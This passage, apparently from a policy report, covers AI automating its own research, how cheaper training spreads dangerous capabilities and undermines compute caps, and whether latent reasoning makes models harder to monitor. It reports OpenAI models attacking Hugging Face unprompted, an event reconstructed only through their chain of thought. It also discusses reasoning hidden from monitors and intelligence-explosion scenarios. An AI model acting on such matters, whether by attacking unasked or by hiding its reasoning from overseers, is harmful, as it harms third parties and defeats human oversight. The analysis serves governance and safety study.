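AlphaEvolve improves a piece of code by trial and selection. A person starts by giving it a description of the problem, a simple first program, and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores any proposed solution. The system then repeats the cycle described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

1. It takes some of the better programs found so far from a database and puts them in a prompt.
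2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but deeper suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program, checks that it gives correct results, and scores it.
4. The best programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps only the best version of its code, while AlphaEvolve keeps many, since a lower-scoring program may contain a trick that the best one lacks. AlphaEvolve weighs a program's score against the need for variety in traits such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

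AlphaEvolve can improve only what its evaluator can score, and it needs to score many candidates. A computer can time a piece of chip code almost instantly, but scoring a new way of training frontier models might require training a large model for each candidate. The method therefore suits engineering problems with quick tests much better than the search for new learning methods.

People also do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months finding the goals and constraints that would guide it to valid solutions.

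### What AlphaEvolve saved

AlphaEvolve has helped to train the models it runs on. It achieved a 23% speedup in one of Gemini's kernels, small programs that each perform a heavily used calculation on a chip. Google DeepMind reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. Even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have saved only about 5%.

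For comparison, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve's change probably didn't reduce training compute, because the kernel does the same multiplication divided into better-sized pieces. The chips finish sooner, which saves Google money but wouldn't help a developer stay under a limit on FLOP.

Most of the other savings in Google's computing are similar. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, up to 32.5% faster. These gains are worth a lot at Google's size, but each can be made only once. They would sustain a software feedback loop only if AlphaEvolve kept finding more.

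AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, from 1969. The saving is about 2%, and Google DeepMind does not report using the method to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found it by making 15 successive changes to a search program that learns by gradients, as neural networks do. The changes altered the program's optimizer, its starting values and the error it minimized. So the system can redesign a learning procedure when the problem is small enough to test repeatedly.

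Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, a far larger gain than Gemini's 1%, most likely because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's code thoroughly. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to Google's later update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's announcement (2025).

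The update lists what Google DeepMind considers AlphaEvolve's most significant successes. The company reported that, on more than 50 open mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. The company gave no success rate for the engineering work, so readers can't tell whether the kernel was one success in five attempts or one in five hundred. It is also unclear whether the two days included the time people spent setting up the problem.

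### Anthropic's account of its own research

AlphaEvolve works on one well-defined problem at a time. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic in June 2026, examines how much of a whole company's research AI now does. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

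Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had earlier guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. All of them were using AI, so they had to imagine working without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

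In one of the report's tests of research ability, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Its average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to how much improvement is still possible in code that experts have already tuned.

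In another test, Claude agents researched whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, but they worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

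Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to try next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone off course, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the person 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both figures held for Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers overall only if they went off course more than about two thirds of the time.

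### From more output to faster progress

Anthropic's figures show that AI does much of the company's work, but they don't measure how much this reduces the compute its training methods need or how much sooner its new models are ready.

Estimates of how much researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress differ widely. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about 40-fold and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

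Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal even if it never learned to choose research directions well. It reasons that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that researchers spend the time between them scaling things up and fixing what breaks, which Claude does well. That may be how researchers spend their time, but it is less clear that this work produces most of the gains in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance of model size and data account for most of the compute that algorithms saved between 2012 and 2023. Even if AI did all the routine work, the largest savings might still depend on new ideas of that kind.

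Anthropic has an interest in how people read its report. Nolan (2026) points out that Anthropic published it while preparing to go public, when evidence that Claude speeds up AI research could attract investors. Anthropic also argues in the report that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. That argument seems unlikely to attract investors, although a warning about a product's power can also work as advertising.

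Other companies' statements are less detailed. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern." Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

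*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and describes company reporting on the subject as "incomplete and uneven." Its co-authors include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is partly the companies' own view.

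### Why the evidence hasn't settled the dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. Based on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concluded that companies' heavy use of AI was real and not just marketing. One participant had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

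The participants still disagreed about where this would lead. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some tasks, and the remaining ones limit the overall pace. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster.
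- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so it may be fast but still depends on them.

In all four, AI writes a growing share of the code in the early years. Anthropic's 80% is therefore compatible with any of them.

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. People who expect fast progress can blame a model's weakness on the software around it and say that better tools will soon fix the problem. When AI succeeds, people who expect slow progress can say that it has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify and check.

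Anthropic reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest. But Anthropic's own analysis found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Observers could disagree about whether review is a lasting limit or the next task that AI will take over.

The evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They warn that there may be little sign of progress at the top until shortly before AI can do all of these tasks. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. TasteVal has since begun to test how well AI chooses experiments. The Claude agents that studied AI supervision still needed people to choose their problem.

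### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

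Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make other dangers arrive sooner. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven discussed compute as a possible limit. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics described a culture of skepticism in which someone who raised the subject might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Company researchers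 also said that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies. More skeptical participants pointed out that the companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors.

These counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those already worried about the subject may have been more likely to accept. They found seven participants by searching for papers on automated research and related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers used in the main comparisons. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal or government use. In the results, though, only 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this outright, and six had mixed views.

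*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, cites more than two dozen sources who say unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are so powerful that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

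A doctoral student in the interviews named two milestones for AI that bear directly on efficiency. One was proposing a new approach to post-training and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. The other was making pretraining significantly more efficient, which the student expected within one or two years. Epoch AI's 2026 experiment tested something like the post-training milestone, and neither of the models that had to invent a method produced one that came close to the human method.

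The participants also disagreed about "red lines," limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise limit can miss the danger it is meant to capture, and a vague one is hard to enforce. For example, a rule against AI improving itself would cover AlphaEvolve's 1% saving as well as a thousandfold one. Skeptics of red lines often preferred rules that require companies to report what they are doing.

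### Measurements that would help

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for tracking automated research and its effects. Several of them would fill gaps in the companies' reports:

| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance, year by year | Whether training methods are improving faster | Better data or larger training runs could also explain a change |
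| Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | How much AI adds to what people can do | Skilled participants are expensive |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether people are moving from doing the work to directing it | Employees' privacy |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing staff with computing | Spending can change for other reasons |
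| Defects in AI-written work, by level of review | Whether human checking is keeping up | Experts disagree about what counts as a defect |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using such measures together, because none is reliable alone. Companies could report the sensitive ones to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can also study the companies. In October 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how AI has accelerated research at Anthropic.

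Chan, Winter and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their spending among human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would help economists estimate *r*, which determines whether a software feedback loop would speed up or die out.

The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance comes closest to measuring how quickly AI designs are becoming more efficient, but public estimates are too rough to show whether the rate is changing. They range from about threefold to 60-fold, so the rate could double without anyone being sure. A company could get a more precise estimate by retraining models with its old and new methods at several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did. It could also record who or what proposed each improvement, as the NanoGPT speedrun already does on a small scale.

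## Analysis of who benefits when training gets cheaper

If AI agents find training methods that need far less compute, more groups could build dangerous systems (premise 4), but the largest companies would benefit too. Cheaper training raises the danger when it lets people who would misuse a harmful capability get it before others have prepared. How likely that is depends on the kind of saving and the kind of harm.

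### One gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the situation with a simple model:

performance = A(H(i))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing. H converts the money into operations, and A converts the operations into performance. H improves as hardware gets cheaper, A improves as algorithms get better, and the two savings multiply. By the paper's figures, the number of operations AI chips did per dollar doubled about every two years, while the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Over four years, that is a fourfold saving from hardware and a 40-fold saving from algorithms, or about 160-fold combined. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in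 2021.

When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company can train with 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller developer with 10²⁵. With today's methods, a dangerous capability X needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more dangerous one, Y, needs 5 × 10²⁶. Then someone publishes a method that cuts every requirement tenfold.

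| | Company (10²⁶ FLOP) | Smaller developer (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| X before the gain (needs 5 × 10²⁵) | Can build it | Cannot |
| Y before the gain (needs 5 × 10²⁶) | Cannot | Cannot |
| X after the gain (needs 5 × 10²⁴) | Can build it | **Can build it** (access effect) |
| Y after the gain (needs 5 × 10²⁵) | **Can build it** (performance effect) | Cannot |

The company is still ahead by the same factor of ten. But two developers can now build X instead of one, and if X is something like a weapon, the company's progress to Y may do little to reduce the danger.

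If both budgets stay fixed, how far the smaller developer lags behind the company depends on the pace of progress. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the company's compute is 2.1 years behind. If it falls 60-fold each year, the lag is less than seven months. Faster progress doesn't change the developers' order, but it leaves everyone less time between the first dangerous model and the second.

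Real budgets change over time. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. This growth widens the leaders' advantage and lets them reach X earlier, but it doesn't delay when the smaller developer can afford X.

### When the leaders' advantage shrinks

A lead in compute matters less on tasks where AI has little room left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times its competitors' compute can't read them noticeably better.

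*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point by comparing a leader whose spending keeps growing exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget, who benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. If the performance measure has an upper limit, the gap between them eventually closes. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That is extremely slow, so on most measures without a limit the leader stays ahead permanently.

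Whether the leader or the small developer appears to gain more in a given skill can depend on how the skill is measured. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if the AI gets any step wrong. The leader's model makes a tenth as many errors as the small developer's, and over some years both models' errors fall tenfold.

| Model | Errors | Success on a 20-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
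|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, now | 1 in 100 steps | 82% | 69 steps |
| Leader, now | 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 693 steps |
| Small developer, later | 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 6,931 steps |

On the 20-step task, the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to less than two. But measured by the length of task each can handle, the gap grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

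Many dangers are like the 20-step task in that they require a fixed level of ability. A criminal who wants to exploit a known software flaw, or a novice who needs guidance through the steps of making a biological weapon, needs a model that is good enough, even if somebody else has a better one. Other dangers are contests, such as breaking into a network while its defenders respond, and the outcome depends partly on whose model is better. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, but it would still lose to the best program on a large computer.

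Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's access to chips can delay a capability of the first kind but can't stop the rival from eventually getting it. They also warn that the gap usually widens before it closes. An official who looked only at the early years could wrongly decide that small developers would never catch up.

### What a head start is worth

The developers that invest the most usually reach a new level of performance first, so they will usually be the first to encounter its dangers. Pilz and colleagues think this gives society critical time to prepare. The leading developer can test its model, warn the government and use the model to build defenses, such as by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even when a rival's model is nearly as good, the leading developer can run many more copies. Governments can use the time to control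 the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

All this assumes that the developer notices the danger, but testing may miss it until the public has the model. A developer can also lose its head start if it releases the model's weights or someone steals them.

Some dangers may not begin with the leading companies. AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 at full speed could do that in about 28 hours. Pilz and colleagues point out that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. When an ability takes so little compute to train, smaller developers could discover it before large companies do.

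A head start also helps little when attacking is much easier than defending. A very good protein model may not find an antidote to a poison that a slightly worse one helped to design. If the danger is that people can't control the model, the leader can't safely use it for defense. A careful company might decline to deploy such a model, but as training got cheaper, more people could build one, and someone less careful might deploy it.

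### How efficiency weakens a limit on training

Governments could try to prevent dangerous models from being built. Barnett's *The Closing Window* considers a regime that bans training runs above a certain size and monitors large clusters of chips. The regime works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and every model below the limit is safe.

Better algorithms undermine both conditions, because they let developers train a dangerous model within the permitted amount of compute and on small clusters that nobody monitors.

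As an assumption, say that a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. Nobody knows the real figure. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid runs above 10²⁴, a hundredth of that. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, the model passes under the limit after

log 100 ÷ log *g* years

The last column of the table shows when a single H100 could train the model in one year, assuming it had enough memory and ran at full speed. At that speed, an H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

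| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the model is under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until one H100 could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Officials could lower the limit every year, but they would need to know how fast. If they lowered it threefold a year while methods improved 60-fold a year, the model would still pass under it after about a year and a half, five months later than if they had left the limit unchanged.

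The 60-fold rate is probably too high for a world with such a treaty. Part of it comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, and the treaty would cut off the supply of new large models. But a limit on training runs would not stop the methods from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

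*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also get around a limit by letting an existing model reason for longer, or by fine-tuning it, which usually takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. Barnett groups longer reasoning with new paradigms because both could produce a dangerous system from a permitted amount of training. But if the reasoning took a lot of compute, it might be possible only on large clusters that the government was already monitoring.

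Barnett rates new paradigms, like ordinary algorithmic progress, as "almost impossible" to reverse. A determined government could find and collect hidden chips, but it could not collect a method that researchers already know. Barnett describes how hard it would be for a country to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model, and it would be even harder to prove that it no longer had an idea. A new paradigm might also leave officials with no useful limit to fall back on.

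The two kinds of failure make each other worse. A thousand hidden H100s running for a year could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is too few to train the assumed dangerous model today. Even if no one smuggled any more, the same chips would be enough in a little over a year at the slowest rate in the table.

### Whether the gain works at small scale

The calculation assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large developers. If the factor is greater at large scale, the limit stays effective for longer. Suppose a method makes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equivalent to an old run 100 times larger, but makes a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to an old run only 40 times larger. A developer at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match an old run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still short of the assumed 10²⁶. A leader using 10²⁶ FLOP would have 250 times as much effective compute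 as that developer, compared with 100 times before.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in pretraining efficiency favored large training runs, which is somewhat reassuring. Fogelson and colleagues show that such gains affect the gap between the leader and a small developer in the same way as faster growth in the leader's spending. The small developer falls further behind, but it still reaches a fixed threshold of dangerous capability as long as its own methods keep improving.

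A cap on compute could also backfire. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that fixed hardware might lead researchers, including an AI improving itself, to methods that suit small training runs. If so, the cap would encourage the kind of research that most undermines it.

### Whether it cuts the cost of training or of running

When models become cheaper to run, more people can use one that somebody else has built, provided its weights are available. Far more people can do this than can train a model, because downloading one takes little skill. Limits on training don't prevent this use once the model exists.

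*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, used test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size of model needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated how much computing power an AI would need to do the work of real campaigns, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would have been enough for any of these campaigns. Someone could buy all ten secondhand for a few thousand dollars.

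The estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for the work, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven. Small models may also be less capable than their high test scores suggest, because developers tune them for the tests. Epoch AI gives the same caveat for its finding that a single top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, can run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

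A government limit on computing low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also block some ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured some of these uses for comparison, including predicting the structure of proteins and transcribing calls to a help line, and all of them needed more computing than the campaigns.

The cost of running a model also determines how much harm one person can do with it. Some attacks take a great deal of computing every time, such as searching a large program for flaws over several days, and cheaper running lets an attacker try them on more targets. Those attacks would stay expensive if only training became cheaper. A method that cuts both costs would be the most dangerous, since a small group could then build a model that nobody else would agree to release and run thousands of copies of it.

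### Whether it stays secret

A company that keeps a method secret gets the performance effect without giving others the access effect. Companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that such advances now spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another laboratory discovers them independently.

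*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and each company's own advantage on a general knowledge test. For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Over the period, shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5.

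Company advantages mattered more among smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small outside developers. Part of this advantage may come from better data or from having a larger model to learn from, which a rival couldn't copy by reading a description. Even within one company, the more efficient models got about 40 times as much from their compute as the less efficient ones, after adjusting for date. This suggests that there is plenty of room for improvement, since no company seems to use its best methods consistently.

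So the techniques that would help a small group most may be the ones that companies now keep private. Secrecy slows their spread to such groups, but it also makes large companies harder to check. A regulator who based a compute limit on public methods would set it too high for a company whose secret methods were 60 times more efficient. That company could truthfully declare a training run of 10²⁴ operations and still produce a model as capable as one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations using public methods. A single leak could also end the secrecy at any time.

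### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use cheaper AI too. In computer security, it could even help them more than attackers, because one fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack and reach a victim.

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, it warned that hacking skills like the model's would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which beat leading American models on one test of finding known software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners. It later released the weights to everyone.

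Several groups have measured how far such open models are behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the leading closed models stood six to seven months earlier.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.
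- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched that June model's cyber skills to those of a closed model from February.

These gaps show how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as the leaders' were. The real gap may be somewhat longer where the estimate relies on public tests, since *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate it by almost a factor of two. A small group that has to train its own model is also further behind than these gaps suggest, because Z.ai is a large developer that chose to give its work away.

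The results so far are mixed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes a month when reports of critical software flaws arrived so fast that people called it "Black October". Security teams were strained and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but public infrastructure kept working. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. He still largely believes this, though he is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly change in how the whole industry handles software.

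The head start probably helped, though nobody can know how the year would have gone without it. It is also early to judge, because an attacker who broke into a network in October may not have used the access yet. Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. An attacker would still need to get people to visit the page, and extra steps like this give defenders a chance to stop the attack.

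Biology offers defenders fewer such chances. Puri observes that it may be much easier to design a pathogen with AI than to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Cheaper AI speeds up only the computing part of each task. Most of the defender's work is in trials, factories and clinics, so the same saving in compute would help the defender less.

### What efficiency is good for

Most people who want cheaper AI have ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that billions of people could use a model that runs on a personal computer. They wouldn't have to send their documents to a company. Pilz and colleagues expect that when individuals and small research groups can train capable models, their broader interests will lead them to try uses that no company would bother with. Small companies have already done well by training cheaper models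 for narrow fields such as finance.

Wider access also limits the power of the few companies that own the most hardware. Fogelson and colleagues warn that where more capability always brings more reward, those companies could set the terms on which everyone else uses AI. Whether many capable models are safer than a few depends on the threat. If one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, each additional developer makes it more likely that someone will build one. If well-behaved systems can contain a harmful one, having many may help. Open models are also easier for independent researchers to examine.

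Efficient training can also save energy. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed would take roughly 19 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. A method that needed a tenth of the compute would save about 17 million of them if the developer built the same model. A company that puts the whole gain into a better model uses as much electricity as before, and the performance effect gives it a reason to. The savings are more certain for people who need a fixed job done, such as a hospital that transcribes its doctors' notes.

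A rule that held back efficient methods would delay these benefits along with the dangers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that some loss of speed is probably worth accepting for safer and less destabilizing development. That conclusion is easier to defend for a method that would help a small group build a biological weapon than for one that cuts everyone's training costs by a few percent.

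## Evidence on whether efficient designs are harder to understand

Premise 4 includes the worry that more efficient designs would be harder to understand. This is separate from the worry that cheaper training would let more people build dangerous systems, which applies even if those systems work exactly as today's do. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that an AI researcher optimizing for efficiency and capability may build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Small models with unreadable reasoning already exist, so researchers can test part of the claim now.

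### Why readable reasoning helps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, passing numbers through all its layers once for each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. Reasoning models can do more by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back.

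In a transformer, that text is also the only way for results from later layers to reach earlier ones, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). If a task needs a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to put some of its reasoning into words. The words usually mean what people would take them to mean, because the model first learned to write by imitating people.

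A chain of thought is useful even though it can leave out things that influenced the answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) points out that some misbehavior shows up only in the chain of thought. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to a policy expert interviewed for *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026).

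### Reasoning without words

Written reasoning takes a lot of computation. At the end of each pass, the model reduces a long list of numbers to a single token, and a hard question may take thousands of tokens. In latent reasoning, the model keeps the intermediate steps as lists of numbers and writes only the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI. Coconut answers a question as follows:

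1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts the hidden reasoning.
2. Its last layer produces a list of numbers. An ordinary model would turn the list into a token, but Coconut feeds the list straight back in as its next input.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six in these experiments.
4. A second marker ends the hidden reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

Coconut starts training as a model that writes out its reasoning steps. The developers then replace the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time, until no written steps are left. CODI learns written and hidden reasoning together, and its training pushes the model's internal activations to match between the two at a key point.

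Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained both designs on school arithmetic problems, starting from two small language models. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average number of tokens per question, counting hidden steps as tokens.

| Method | GPT-2 Small: correct | Tokens | Llama 3.2 1B: correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
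| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

CODI used less than half as many tokens as written reasoning. It scored about as well on the smaller model, but 3.4 percentage points lower on the larger one. Coconut used even fewer tokens than CODI and scored lower, although its score on the larger model is about ten points below a previously published result.

On one set of logic puzzles, the models did well because of their training, and the hidden reasoning added almost nothing. The apparent saving was much larger on these puzzles, with latent models using about 9 tokens instead of 93 and losing almost no accuracy. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the hidden steps, the models gave nearly the same answers. When they trained a single model to answer in every mode, its accuracy on the puzzles when answering immediately was within half a percentage point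 of its accuracy with latent reasoning.

### The model in the Live Science report

In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported a much larger saving, from a model that its developers say costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The figure comes from *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the AI company Pathway and outside evaluators.

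BDH-CQ solves the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model reads the pairs one by one and updates a memory, without changing its weights. It combines that memory with the new grid in a workspace of internal numbers and repeatedly applies the same calculation to the workspace. Then it converts the result into a finished grid, without putting its reasoning into words at any point.

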